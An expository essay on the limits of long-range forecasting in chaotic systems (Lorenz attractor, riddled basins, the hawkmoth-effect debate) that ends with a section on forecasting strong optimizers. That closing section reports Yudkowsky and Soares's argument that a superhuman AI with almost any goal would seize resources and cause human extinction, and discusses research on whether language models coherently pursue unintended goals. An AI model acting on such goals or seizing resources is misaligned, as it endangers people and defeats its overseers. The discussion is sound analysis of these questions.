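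Tucker's computer-assisted proof uses interval arithmetic rather than an ordinary simulation. This method replaces each number with a range certain to contain the true value, so rounding errors widen the range but cannot make the result false. As Luzzatto and colleagues explain, Tucker found a region of the crossing surface to which trajectories starting there always return, unless they run into the motionless state. He also found, at each point of the region, a narrow cone of directions that the return map carries strictly inside the cone at the next point. Errors in these directions grow exponentially over many returns but, to general surprise, not at every return, because the one-dimensional map shrinks small distances in some places.

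The main obstacle was the motionless state at the origin, which belongs to the attractor. Trajectories slow down near it, and there is no upper limit on how long they take to pass. Following them numerically would let the ranges grow without limit too. Tucker therefore changed coordinates near the origin to put the equations into a simpler form he could handle analytically, and used the computer everywhere else.

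According to Araujo and colleagues, Tucker established that the Lorenz equations have a strange attractor and exactly one SRB measure, which covers the whole attractor. The attractor is robust, which means it persists under any sufficiently small change to the equations. *Statistical stability of Geometric Lorenz attractors* (2012) states that for attractors of this type, the SRB measure gives the long-run statistics of trajectories from almost every starting point in the basin.

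These results concern averages over time, but a forecast for one distant date also requires mixing, which Luzzatto and colleagues proved in the work Werndl cites. Without mixing, trajectories that cross the surface together could keep doing so forever, as they would if every return took the same time. Each trajectory would still have the right averages, but a forecaster who knew the phase would have an advantage at any future date. Mixing was easier to prove because trajectories slow down near the origin, the state that made Tucker's computation difficult. This slowing makes the return times too unequal for trajectories to stay in step.

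Few chaotic systems have proofs this strong. The Rössler system, another set of three simple equations, has an attractor that looks as convincing as Lorenz's in simulations. But its return map folds the surface, and near the fold no cones of the kind Tucker used can exist. Caby reports a result by Galias, who changed two of the constants from their classical value of 0.2 by less than 2 × 10⁻²² and found a stable cycle that closes after 97 returns. The range of values that produces the cycle is about 4 × 10⁻³⁸ wide, too narrow for any experiment to reach deliberately, but the cycle's existence rules out a proof that holds for all nearby constants.

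In November, Caby gave the first proof that any Rössler system has an SRB measure. The proof covers a set of values of a third constant, c. The set has positive total length and lies within 0.00006 of the classical value, 5.7, but no one yet knows whether it includes 5.7 itself. The attractors in the proof are small and lie near one particular orbit, and Caby does not identify them with the large attractor seen in simulations. The forecast of the distribution on the large attractor still rests on numerical evidence.

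### Right averages from wrong trajectories

Goluskin's trajectory lasted ten million time units, but a computer with ordinary precision makes rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁵, and by the horizon formula these make the path inaccurate after about 40 time units. Nearly all of the computed trajectory therefore differs from the true trajectory with the same starting point. We need an argument to show that its average is still right.

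The usual argument is shadowing. In a uniformly hyperbolic system, if the error at each step is small enough, some true trajectory with a slightly different start stays close to the computed one the whole way. Uniformly hyperbolic means that every direction other than the direction of motion either stretches or shrinks at no less than some fixed rate. Errors in the shrinking directions die out. Errors in the stretching directions grow, but they shrink when one runs the system backwards, so a tiny adjustment to the start is enough to cancel all of them.

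This does not settle the matter for the Lorenz system because, as Araujo and colleagues note, its attractor contains the motionless state and so is not uniformly hyperbolic. More generally, the true trajectory that the computer follows may be one of the exceptions. Suppose a computer stores a number between 0 and 1 to sixteen decimal digits, and repeatedly multiplies it by ten and drops the whole-number part. It makes no errors, so it follows a true trajectory exactly. But after sixteen steps the digits run out and the state stays at zero, whereas a typical trajectory keeps visiting every part of the interval.

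Other results help fill the gap for Lorenz-type attractors. *Statistical stability of Geometric Lorenz attractors* shows that the SRB measure changes only slightly when the equations change slightly, so a small error in the model causes a small error in the averages. This result doesn't quite cover rounding, which does not amount to a smooth change in the equations. *Computing geometric Lorenz attractors with arbitrary precision* (2017) proves that an algorithm can compute both the attractor and its physical measure to any desired precision from the equations, without a measurement of the system's present state.

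A rule that a model learns from data is only approximate. The Lorenz system is a common test for such models because researchers know its attractor well. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026), a tutorial, generates a trajectory that starts a billionth of a unit from zero in each variable, and estimates the largest exponent by a linear fit over the first 25 time units. Starting so close to zero hardly matters, because small deviations from the motionless state grow at a rate of 11.83 and reach the wings in about two time units. A learned model can pass or fail such a test regardless of how well it forecasts the path. The networks that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained only on slow variables forecast those variables well but had the wrong exponent. Conversely, a model whose path soon goes wrong may still have nearly the right attractor if its rule is close enough to the true one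 and the attractor is robust.

### Two kinds of climate prediction

Lorenz's two kinds of climate prediction need different information. Predicting how the climate will change over time requires knowing its present condition. In the Lorenz equations, a simple analogue is the probability that x is positive, which depends for a while on the wing where a forecaster last observed the state. Predicting how the climate would differ under other conditions requires comparing long-run statistics, which do not depend on the present state.

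The constant ρ, the strength of the heating, represents an outside condition. If it rises from 28 to 30, the highest possible average of z rises from 27 to 29, which we can know without following a trajectory. Because the system is statistically stable, a small enough change in ρ will not make the averages jump. In the climate, the corresponding change might be a doubling of carbon dioxide, and the forecast would give the new frequency of heatwaves but not their dates.

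Courts may come to depend on predictions of the second kind. *(Some) Weather Probabilities are Ontic and Objective* (Franklin, 2025) describes attempts to win compensation from companies and countries with high past emissions. The claimants compare the probability of an extreme event at today's level of emissions with its probability had emissions been much lower. Franklin, a philosopher, argues that the claim would be weak if such probabilities only measured someone's ignorance, because a change in them could not then be a change in the world.

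Franklin replies that chaos makes these probabilities objective. Almost any distribution of starting states converges on the attractor's own distribution, so forecasters who disagree about the present state come to agree about the probabilities. Outside disturbances help by pushing the system away from the starting states that are exceptions. Franklin limits the argument to some medium-term weather predictions. Extending it to the climate also requires assuming that conditions change slowly enough for the statistics to adjust. The attractor may also change in ways that are hard to foresee.

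### What remains predictable without friction

A system without friction has no attractor, although chaos still stretches a ball of starting states into ever finer threads. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that long-range forecasts of such systems are still possible, but only of what is determined by their conserved quantities, which stay constant as the system moves.

Wentworth's example is a billiard table with no friction and perfectly elastic balls. Each collision multiplies any error in a ball's direction, so the positions soon become unpredictable. The total energy stays constant, so an error in measuring it doesn't grow. The best long-run forecast is therefore the most spread-out distribution of positions and speeds that has the measured energy.

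A forecast can get worse even in a system whose motion is exactly reversible, where in principle no information disappears. Wentworth's explanation is that the information ends up in a form the forecaster can't use. The forecaster knows only the first few digits of each position, and collisions mix these with later digits that nobody has measured. Similarly, learning that two hidden coins landed the same way up gives you information about the pair but doesn't help you guess either coin.

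A gas is like a billiard table with far more balls, and the same argument explains why physicists can predict its temperature and pressure from its energy, volume and number of particles, without following any particle. Wentworth describes a table with ten moving balls. Someone adds ten balls at rest, which halves the average energy per ball, and then halves the table's area by moving a wall inward. If the balls are small and the wall moves slowly, this compression doubles the average energy, because the wall does work on the balls that strike it. The average ends up roughly where it began, whatever the balls' initial positions.

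Conserved quantities don't always determine the answer. Wentworth also imagines a small pressure pad on the table that releases more balls when a ball hits it. The final energy then depends on whether a ball hits the pad, which depends on details that chaos has made unpredictable. The forecaster can give only a probability for each outcome. Wentworth claims that, after enough time, no realistic measurement of the starting positions would improve on the probabilities that follow from the conserved quantities.

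In support, he points out that most functions are as sensitive as a chaotic system. If a function that turns a million bits into a single yes or no is picked at random, someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the bits can hardly do better than guess. Predictability therefore seems to be the exception that needs explaining. But physical laws are not random functions, so the comparison alone cannot show how any particular system behaves.

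The claim is strictly true only if "conserved quantity" is defined very broadly. In frictionless systems with both regular and chaotic regions, a trajectory never leaves the region where it starts, so knowing that region remains useful forever, even when all the regions have the same energy. One can count the region as a conserved quantity, but then finding all the conserved quantities may be as hard as understanding the whole system.

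The two kinds of system need different information for a long-range forecast. For the Lorenz equations, the long-run average of z is 23.55 from almost any starting point, so the forecaster does not have to measure the state. For a gas in a sealed and insulated box, the forecaster has to measure the energy once. If the gas is ideal, a 1 per cent error in that measurement causes a 1 per cent error in the predicted temperature, however far ahead the forecast goes.

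## When the destination cannot be forecast either

The Lorenz equations with ρ = 28 are a favourable case for long-range forecasting. They have a single attractor, ρ stays fixed, a computer can work out the long-run averages, and the forecaster knows the equations exactly. If any of these conditions fails, the destination may be as hard to forecast as the path.

### Two attractors with a fractal boundary

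At ρ = 20, the Lorenz equations have no chaotic attractor. Both states of steady convection are stable, and almost every trajectory ends in one of them. Many trajectories first wander between the two wings, much as they would at ρ = 28, and which state they settle into depends on tiny details of where they started. The forecaster knows that the fluid will end up turning steadily, but not in which direction.

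Grebogi, McDonald, Ott and Yorke (1983), in *Final State Sensitivity*, worked out how much a better measurement helps in such cases. Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state to within an error ε. The destination is uncertain if some other start within ε leads to a different attractor. The fraction of starts that are uncertain in this sense follows a power law:

f(ε) ≈ C·ε^α, with α = D − d

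Here C is a constant, D is the dimension of the state space and d is the dimension of the boundary between the basins. The law comes from covering the boundary with boxes of side ε. This takes about ε^(−d) boxes, each with a volume of ε^D, so the region close to the boundary has a volume of about ε^(D−d).

If the boundary between two basins in a plane is a smooth curve, α is 2 − 1 = 1, and reducing the measurement error tenfold reduces the uncertain fraction tenfold. A fractal boundary has a higher dimension, so α is smaller. With α = 0.1, reducing the uncertain fraction tenfold requires reducing the error by a factor of 10^(1/0.1), or ten billion.

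An example with almost this value of α uses the map that multiplies a number by ten and drops the whole part. The system goes to a resting state A as soon as the number is at least 0.8 but below 0.9, and to a resting state B as soon as it is 0.9 or more. The first 8 or 9 in the starting number's decimal digits therefore decides the outcome, so 0.3718 leads to A and 0.3719 to B. A forecaster who knows the first n digits cannot name the destination if none of them is an 8 or 9. This happens for a fraction 0.8ⁿ of starts, which is about 10.7 per cent for ten digits and 1.2 per cent for twenty. The boundary consists of the numbers that contain no 8 or 9. Its dimension is log₁₀ 8, or about 0.903, so α is about 0.097.

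The forecaster can still give odds, since half of the undecided starts go to A and half to B. But odds of one to one are no help to someone who needs to know the destination of a particular trajectory. (For an optimizer, the counterpart of not knowing the basin is not knowing the goal.)

### Riddled basins

When the boundary between basins is fractal, a precise enough measurement of the starting point shows which attractor almost any trajectory will reach. In some other systems, no measurement, however precise, can guarantee that a trajectory will end on a particular attractor.

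One such system adds a second variable, y, to the original multiply-by-ten map for x. At each step, y halves if the first digit of x is from 0 to 6, and doubles if it is 7, 8 or 9. If y ever reaches 1, the system moves to an attractor B. Otherwise y shrinks towards zero and the system approaches A, the line y = 0, along which x keeps moving chaotically.

Suppose y starts at 1/8. It reaches B only if, at some point, it has doubled three more times than it has halved. For random digits, the probability of ever getting one doubling ahead is 0.3/0.7, or 3/7, so the probability of getting three ahead is (3/7)³, or about 7.9 per cent. The other 92.1 per cent of starts end on A. But the forecaster can't rule out B for any of these starts, however many digits are known, because the unknown digits might begin with enough 9s to bring y up to 1. Every neighbourhood of a start that leads to A therefore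 contains a positive volume of starts that lead to B. Mathematicians call a basin with this property riddled.

The forecaster can sometimes be certain of B, because the known digits may already bring y to 1. A riddled basin rules out certainty about A, but measuring more digits can still justify high confidence in it. For example, if 14 of the first 20 digits halve y and it has not reached 1 along the way, the remaining chance of B is (3/7)¹¹, or about one in 11,000.

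A meets neither definition of an attractor given earlier, because some starts arbitrarily close to it end up at B. Work on riddled basins uses the mathematician John Milnor's looser definition, which requires only that an attractor draw in a positive volume of starts. The example also depends on y staying exactly zero once it is zero. Two identical chaotic circuits have this property if y is the difference between their states, because once the states match, they continue to match. A slight mismatch between the circuits would destroy this property.

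### When the attractor disappears

Conditions can also change during a forecast. The Lorenz attractor survives any small enough change in ρ from 28, but not a fall to 24. Just below 24.74, the chaotic attractor coexists with two stable states of steady convection, each surrounded by an unstable cycle at the edge of its basin. As ρ falls further, the cycles widen, and at about 24.06 they touch the chaotic attractor. Below that value, trajectories on the wings eventually pass one of the cycles and settle into a steady state, so the wings no longer form an attractor. Grebogi, Ott and Yorke named this kind of event a crisis.

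A crisis may leave no obvious sign in the record of past states. The logistic map with r = 4 keeps x between 0 and 1 for ever. If r is slightly larger, rx(1 − x) exceeds 1 when x is in a gap around 1/2, about √(r − 4)/2 wide. A trajectory that lands in the gap goes above 1, then below 0, and then to minus infinity. For r = 4.0001 the gap is 0.005 wide, and chaotic motion lands in it about once every 300 steps, compared with about once every 3,000 steps for r = 4.000001. Until then, the trajectory has nearly the same statistics as at r = 4.

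In another type of crisis, the attractor suddenly expands. When r is just below 3.857, the logistic map's attractor consists of three narrow bands. Just above that value, trajectories range over the whole interval from about 0.13 to 0.96, though close to the crisis they still spend most of their time in the old bands. A forecast based on the old bands is then badly wrong about the set but may still be nearly right about the distribution.

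### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Cristopher Moore (1990) showed in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* that some questions about a system's long-run behavior have no general method of solution, even when the forecaster knows the system's law and starting state exactly. Moore described systems that imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time.

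Two numbers can fully describe a Turing machine at any step. The digits of one give the tape to the right of the current cell, the digits of the other give the tape to the left, and a few leading digits give the machine's internal state. Each step changes only leading digits and moves a digit from one number to the other. If the two numbers are the coordinates of a point in a square, this rule cuts the square into finitely many pieces, stretches or squeezes each piece, and moves it to a new place. Moore showed that smooth motion, such as that of a particle in a three-dimensional potential, can also simulate the machine.

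In a dynamical system that simulates a universal Turing machine, the machine halts exactly when the system's state enters a certain region. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether a machine will halt. So no algorithm can decide, for every starting state, whether the trajectory will ever enter that region. If entering the region means coming to rest, even whether a starting state belongs to a basin of attraction is undecidable.

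Moore's theorem applies to systems that can imitate any Turing machine and whose starting states are specified with unlimited precision. It rules out a single method that works for every starting state, but a proof might still settle any particular one. If a disturbance changes the twentieth digit of one of the numbers describing the state, a tape cell about twenty places away changes too, and the machine makes a mistake when it gets there. Physical systems always have such disturbances, so the theorem limits calculations about exact laws more than forecasts about real objects.

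Sometimes the long-run distribution cannot be computed either. For the logistic map with r = 4, a typical trajectory spends a share (2/π)·arcsin √x of its time below x, so it is below 0.1 about 20 per cent of the time. In *How to Lose at Monte Carlo*, Cristóbal Rojas and Michael Yampolsky (2020) proved that for certain other values of r between 0 and 4, almost all starting points also lead to a single long-run distribution, but no algorithm can compute it to arbitrary precision.

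The title refers to the usual way of estimating such distributions, which is to run simulations from random starts and count how often they visit each region. The counts along a typical exact trajectory still approach the right shares. But no program can calculate how long to run for a given accuracy, because such a program could also compute the distribution, which is uncomputable. A forecaster can therefore never be sure of having simulated for long enough. The result holds only for special values of r, and it does not affect the Lorenz-type attractors, whose physical measure is computable.

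### A slightly wrong law

Forecasters of real systems never know the exact law. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that this is a more serious obstacle than chaos, because it undermines even forecasts that give only probabilities. Their argument has four premises:

1. If a forecaster knows the law exactly, chaos rules out long-range forecasts of the state but leaves accurate probability forecasts possible.
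2. Models of real systems have structural error, which means that their equations differ in form from the true law, so that no choice of constants would make them right.
3. In a nonlinear system, a very small structural error can make probability forecasts badly wrong.
4. No general result guarantees that this won't happen, and theorems about structural stability suggest that it is common.

They conclude that nobody should treat a nonlinear model's output as probabilities without reason to think the model is structurally stable. They call the damage done by small structural errors the hawkmoth effect, a name Thompson chose. In *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, Thompson and Smith describe it as sensitivity to a model's equations, by analogy with the butterfly effect, which is sensitivity to the starting state.

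The first premise is the standard view. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, calls it uncontroversial that climate models have structural error. The other two premises are disputed.

#### The fish pond

The evidence for the third premise is a thought experiment about fish in a pond. Let x be the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. One forecaster, the Freshman Apprentice, believes that the density next week will be 4x(1 − x), which is the logistic map with r = 4. The true law is

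0.9·4x(1 − x) + 0.1·(16/5)(x − 2x³ + x⁴)

The two laws never differ by more than 0.005 in a single step. The Senior Apprentice knows the true law, but neither apprentice can measure the present density exactly. Both start with the same 1,024 slightly different densities, all compatible with the measurement, and run each one forward. They then divide the range from 0 to 1 into 32 bins and use the share of runs in each bin as that bin's probability.

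After two and four weeks, the apprentices' forecasts largely overlapped. After eight weeks they did not overlap, and the true density was where the Senior expected it, not where the Freshman did. To check that this was not bad luck, Frigg and colleagues repeated the experiment from 2,048 random starting points. They measured the disagreement by relative entropy, the average of ln(p/q) weighted by p, where p is the Freshman's probability for a bin and q is the Senior's. It is 0 for identical forecasts, and its maximum in this experiment was about 10.4. After eight weeks, the forecasts agreed well for about a quarter of the starting points, but the relative entropy was 7 or more for almost half of the 2,048.

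Even the four-week forecasts were not good enough for setting betting odds. The Freshman opened a casino that took bets on the density four weeks ahead and set each payout at one divided by the model's probability. Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each and staked a tenth of their money every round on outcomes within a fixed range of probabilities. The gamblers had no information that the casino lacked. After 2,500 rounds, seven had at least ten times their original money and two had nothing. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1 million and tried 2,048 starting distributions. Most casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds, and the last failed after 40.

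The casino's biggest losses came from outcomes with a modelled probability near zero, because bets on them paid enormous sums when they won. The casino survived when it set no probability below 0.2, which capped every payout at five times the stake. Frigg and colleagues suggest that forecasters with imperfect models should quote odds of this kind, although the numbers behind these odds no longer add up to one and so are not probabilities.

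The horizon formula explains the timing. Errors in the logistic map with r = 4 double at each step on average, so an error of 0.005 takes ln(1/0.005)/ln 2, or about 7.6 steps, to grow as large as the whole range. The Freshman's error in the law acted like a new measurement error every week, and the 1,024 runs did not include it. Adding a random error of about 0.005 at each step would have made the forecast much more spread out by week eight. That forecast would have had little value, but it would not have given high confidence to a wrong result.

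Frigg and colleagues discuss the more ambitious remedy of averaging the forecasts of many models, weighted by how likely each model is to be true. They object that nobody can define the set of all possible models or find a non-arbitrary way to weight them. This objection matters to anyone who wants exactly the right probabilities, but a forecaster who only wants to avoid overconfidence just needs a rough idea of how large the model's errors are from one step to the next. Past forecasts can provide this for predictions a few days ahead, but not for a climate that nobody has yet observed.

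#### What the stability theorems imply

The fourth premise is meant to show that the pond is not a special case. A law is structurally stable if every law close enough to it is topologically equivalent to it. Two laws are topologically equivalent if a continuous relabelling of the states, with a continuous inverse, turns the trajectories of one into those of the other. They are close if both their values and their derivatives are close.

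Peixoto proved in 1962 that every flow on a closed two-dimensional surface has structurally stable flows arbitrarily near it, but flows on these surfaces cannot be chaotic. In 1966 Stephen Smale found a four-dimensional space with an open set of flows, none of which is structurally stable, so a flow in that set has no structurally stable flows near it. Mañé and Hayashi later completed the proof that a system is structurally stable if and only if it satisfies Axiom A, which is essentially uniform hyperbolicity, and a condition on how its stretching and contracting directions cross.

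These theorems do not yet cover forecasts. Frigg and colleagues expect probability forecasts to diverge when the true law is structurally unstable, but they call this a plausible assumption and know of no rigorous proof. They therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction.

Structural stability seems to be the wrong test, though, because a model can be topologically equivalent to the true law and still give unreliable forecasts from a given start. In the pond example, the true law and the Freshman's model both rise from 0 to exactly 1 at x = 1/2 and fall back to 0, and standard results on one-humped maps imply that they are topologically equivalent. They therefore have the same kinds of trajectories, but the model's forecasts still fail because the relabelling that matches those trajectories moves the starting point slightly, and chaos magnifies the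 difference.

The Lorenz equations are structurally unstable, but their long-run statistics are stable. The structural instability follows from the theorem of Mañé and Hayashi, because the Lorenz attractor is not uniformly hyperbolic. A forecaster using a slightly wrong version of the equations would lose track of the path but still get the long-run statistics nearly right.

The pond experiment also looks least alarming in the long run. After 16 and 32 weeks, the two apprentices' forecasts became similar again, and both approached the long-run distribution of the logistic map. Frigg and colleagues reply that we cannot expect this in general, because similar laws need not have similar long-run distributions.

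A small error in the logistic map can change its long-run behaviour. Using r = 3.99027 instead of 4 changes the map by less than 0.0025 at every point, half the Freshman's error. Yet almost every trajectory then settles into a cycle of five values, at about 0.010, 0.038, 0.147, 0.500 and 0.998. A forecaster using this model for a pond that follows the r = 4 law would eventually give zero probability to 27 of the 32 bins, although the true density is positive in all of them. Whether a small error in the law matters in the long run therefore depends on the system and the kind of error, and it has to be checked in each case because no general theorem about structural stability settles it.

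#### The reply and the rejoinder

The main critics are the philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors. In *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, Goodwin and Winsberg (2016) treat the case against climate models as an argument by analogy and look for ways the analogy with the pond fails. In *An antidote for hawkmoths*, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) criticize the mathematics.

The first objection is to the comparison with the butterfly effect. Chaos makes the error grow exponentially from almost every nearby start, whereas a lack of structural stability guarantees only that some nearby law has trajectories of a different kind. It implies nothing about how large the difference in a forecast will be or how soon it will appear. Nor can we assume that almost every nearby law behaves badly, because sets of laws, unlike sets of states, have no natural measure of volume.

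They also deny that the pond supports the general claim. The results that Frigg and colleagues cite for maps concern diffeomorphisms, which are smooth and have smooth inverses. The logistic map is not one, since two different values of x usually lead to the same next value. The largest one-step error is also a poor measure of how close two models are. For example, at r = 4 the logistic map leaves x = 0.75 unchanged. Flattening the graph to a constant 0.75 between 0.748 and 0.752, and joining the ends steeply to the rest, changes the map by no more than about 0.005 anywhere. But a trajectory that lands on the flat piece then stays at 0.75 forever. Few scientists would call this a small correction to a model of fish, and it isn't small under the definition of structural stability either, because the slope has changed by 2.

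Nabergall and colleagues also repeat Winsberg and Goodwin's earlier point that climate projections are predictions of Lorenz's second kind, which do not start from a measurement of the present state. It therefore does not matter that the two forecasts diverge in week eight. But Frigg and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that the real climate is not stationary, so it has no invariant measure for the forecasts to approach. This rules out a direct appeal to the long-run distribution, but a slowly changing climate may still have statistics that a slightly wrong model gets roughly right.

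Part of the disagreement is about how much the argument would prove. Frigg and colleagues insist that it casts no doubt on human-caused climate change, which basic physics and observations support. They are criticizing detailed forecasts such as those of UKCP09, a British project that offered probabilities for the temperature on the hottest day of 2080 in central London. Nabergall and colleagues answer that nothing in the argument limits it to detailed forecasts. They point out that attributing warming to human activity also requires a model, since nobody can observe a world without the extra emissions. If a small structural error could ruin any quantitative result from a nonlinear model, it could also ruin that attribution.

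The critics later softened their position. In the 2017 draft of *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, they claimed that nothing comes close to having the features attributed to the hawkmoth effect. In the abstract of the 2020 revision, they accepted that model error does seem to destroy forecast skill faster than ordinary chaos in some cases, and asked how common such cases are.

In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reject the criticisms and restate the claim as a conditional. They write that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how well the model can produce probabilities fit for decisions. This claim is narrower than the warning about nonlinear models in general, but it still attributes the limit to structural instability. The Lorenz equations are a counterexample for forecasts of long-run averages. Forecasts from a particular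 starting state do face the limit, but they also face it in structurally stable chaotic systems.

According to Lam, both sides agree that structural error is a real worry in some cases, but they disagree about how widely it applies and what role structural stability plays. Lam defends Frigg and colleagues' claim that a topological difference between a model and its target can matter for decisions even without a measure of its size, for example if the model has a different set of attractors. But Lam thinks it is hopeless to demand proof that a climate model is structurally stable, and this requirement would probably disqualify most climate models. Smale's theorem also leaves open the possibility that particular classes of climate models are stable. Lam would instead have modellers check that the specific results they rely on hold under plausible changes to the model.

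Researchers have not settled which changes to a climate model's equations count as small, or how long those changes take to affect a projection. Lam suggests starting with how the sources of uncertainty change as projections reach further ahead, and cites an analysis by Hawkins and Sutton of surface temperature averaged over a decade. The further ahead the projection, the more the differences between models tend to outweigh the climate's natural variability.

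## The claim that a strong optimizer's outcome can be forecast

Anyone who expects Garry Kasparov to win a chess game has to reason from what he wants and how well he plays, because nobody has equations for his play like those used to forecast the Lorenz attractor.

### Kasparov, Mr. G and the airport

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on Read the Sequences describes a chess game between Kasparov and a grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, he can only guess the best move, and he would guess the same move for either player. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change his predictions of individual moves, so the belief may seem untestable.

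He answers that the belief is about results. It is the probability he assigns to a Kasparov win, counting a resignation by Mr. G as a win. Someone who gives a Kasparov win 75 per cent, a draw 20 per cent and a loss 5 per cent expects him to score 0.85 points per game, since a draw is worth half a point. One could check whether that is about right over a hundred games without predicting any moves.

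In the essay's other example, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He cannot tell which way the car will turn at each junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district and took entirely different roads. His confidence depends on believing that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city.

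Yudkowsky contrasts this with two more familiar ways of predicting. One is to run a model forward step by step, as with the planets. The other is to use a formula. If a coin showing heads turns over every minute, we can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without working through the minutes in between. The same formula also predicts the coin's face at every earlier minute, whereas the passenger can predict only the end of the journey.

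### Vingean uncertainty

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes being less sure of a more capable agent's exact actions but more sure of their result. The term is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An editor once rejected his attempt at a story about a human with amplified intelligence, saying that nobody could write it.

Arbital illustrates this claim with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. The programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its moves by intuition. They still knew that it chose moves to win.

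Being unsure of the moves does not mean having no probabilities for them. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, an observer can give each of them 5 per cent and be well calibrated. (Arbital also imagines a player that picks its moves at random from the observer's own probabilities, about whose results the observer would expect something very different.)

Vingean uncertainty may disappear in a domain that is simple and closed enough. Many adults know the best play in noughts and crosses, so no machine can surprise them by playing better.

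### The premises

The case for forecasting an optimizer's outcome needs four premises:

1. The observer knows the optimizer's goal well enough to say which outcomes meet it.
2. The optimizer keeps pursuing that goal until the end.
3. The optimizer can reach an outcome that meets the goal from where it starts.
4. The optimizer is sufficiently better than whatever opposes it.

If all four premises hold, the outcome will probably meet the goal. But small doubts about each premise add up. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, can be only about 66 per cent sure that all four hold.

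### Knowing the goal

An observer can get the goal slightly wrong even in chess, where the rules and the prize money usually make it clear. Leela Chess Zero, an engine based on a neural network, has versions that play with a handicap, such as starting without a rook. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these versions, explains that they often allow an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. They treat every opponent as strong enough to score 50 per cent despite the handicap, so they will take a draw even against a weak player they would probably beat. An observer who assumed that Leela always plays for a win would expect too few draws.

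Outside games, an observer usually has to infer a system's goal from its past behaviour. If the observer counts whatever the system brings about as its goal, the claim that it will achieve its goal is circular and predicts nothing. Arbital's version avoids this problem by using old results to predict new ones, and those predictions can turn out wrong. If a system's past actions varied widely but all led to a result that is easy to describe, the observer can guess that this result is the goal and expect it again in new circumstances.

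Past results usually fit more than one goal, though. A taxi driver who has always taken the quickest route may want to save passengers time or to fit in more fares. The two goals lead to different routes when a slower one pays better.

No rule book specifies an AI system's goals. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers cannot choose which goals training will produce. They still forecast that a superhuman AI would cause human extinction, because an AI with almost any goal would have a use for the energy and materials on which people depend. On their argument, an observer can forecast this outcome without knowing the AI's particular goal.

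Arbital makes the more general point that an observer may be more confident about how an agent pursues its goal than about what the goal is. For example, someone who found a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for.

This answer relies on a claim about nearly all the goals a system might have, instead of on a known goal, and such a claim can fail. Someone watching an unfamiliar game played with chess pieces might expect both players to try to keep their pieces. That would be right for most such games but wrong for losing chess, in which players try to give all their pieces away. The book's forecast therefore needs an argument about which goals training makes likely, while the forecast about Kasparov doesn't because his goal is known.

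### Steady pursuit

The forecast that a strong player will win depends on the player trying to win throughout the game. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned whether a superintelligent AI would be "supercoherent", meaning that it would consistently pursue a single goal. He pointed out that humans seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet their behaviour is inconsistent and their objectives change over time.

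He and his co-authors later measured something related in language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 1 has a squared error of 1, all of it from bias. A model that answers 1 half the time and −1 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

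They used a version of this measure suited to multiple-choice questions. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. They did the research in the summer of 2025 on models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family.

Their most robust finding was that the longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Because models reason for longer on harder questions, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the cause may lie in the questions. A short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can justify more. In that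 case, the finding would reveal little about the models.

Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a simple surface. Each model then had to continue from its own predictions. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

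RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that in most of the experiments model size either made no difference or made errors more coherent. He adds that the small models in the downhill experiment missed the lowest point because they were not able to reach it, not because they were aiming at another point.

RobertM objects mainly to the measure. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would almost always come very close to its target, yet its error-incoherence would be nearly 1. He asks why such a score should reassure anyone about a model's goals.

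Two of the paper's authors replied in the discussion of RobertM's post. One agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The other apologised for a hastily written blog post but defended the paper. The measure is meant to separate how a model fails from how often it fails. This author argued that if RobertM's imagined model did pursue an unintended goal, the goal would probably differ from run to run, which would be much better than a consistent one.

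Total error matters for forecasting that the outcome will meet the goal, and larger models generally had less of it. The split between bias and variance matters for forecasting failures. An observer who has seen one failure can roughly predict what the next will look like if the model's errors are mostly bias, but not if they are mostly variance.

The experiments also compare separate runs, whereas the premise concerns steadiness within a single run. A system could adopt a different goal in each run and keep it until the run ends. One of the authors acknowledged that the paper had not studied whether a model's errors within a single run are consistent with each other.

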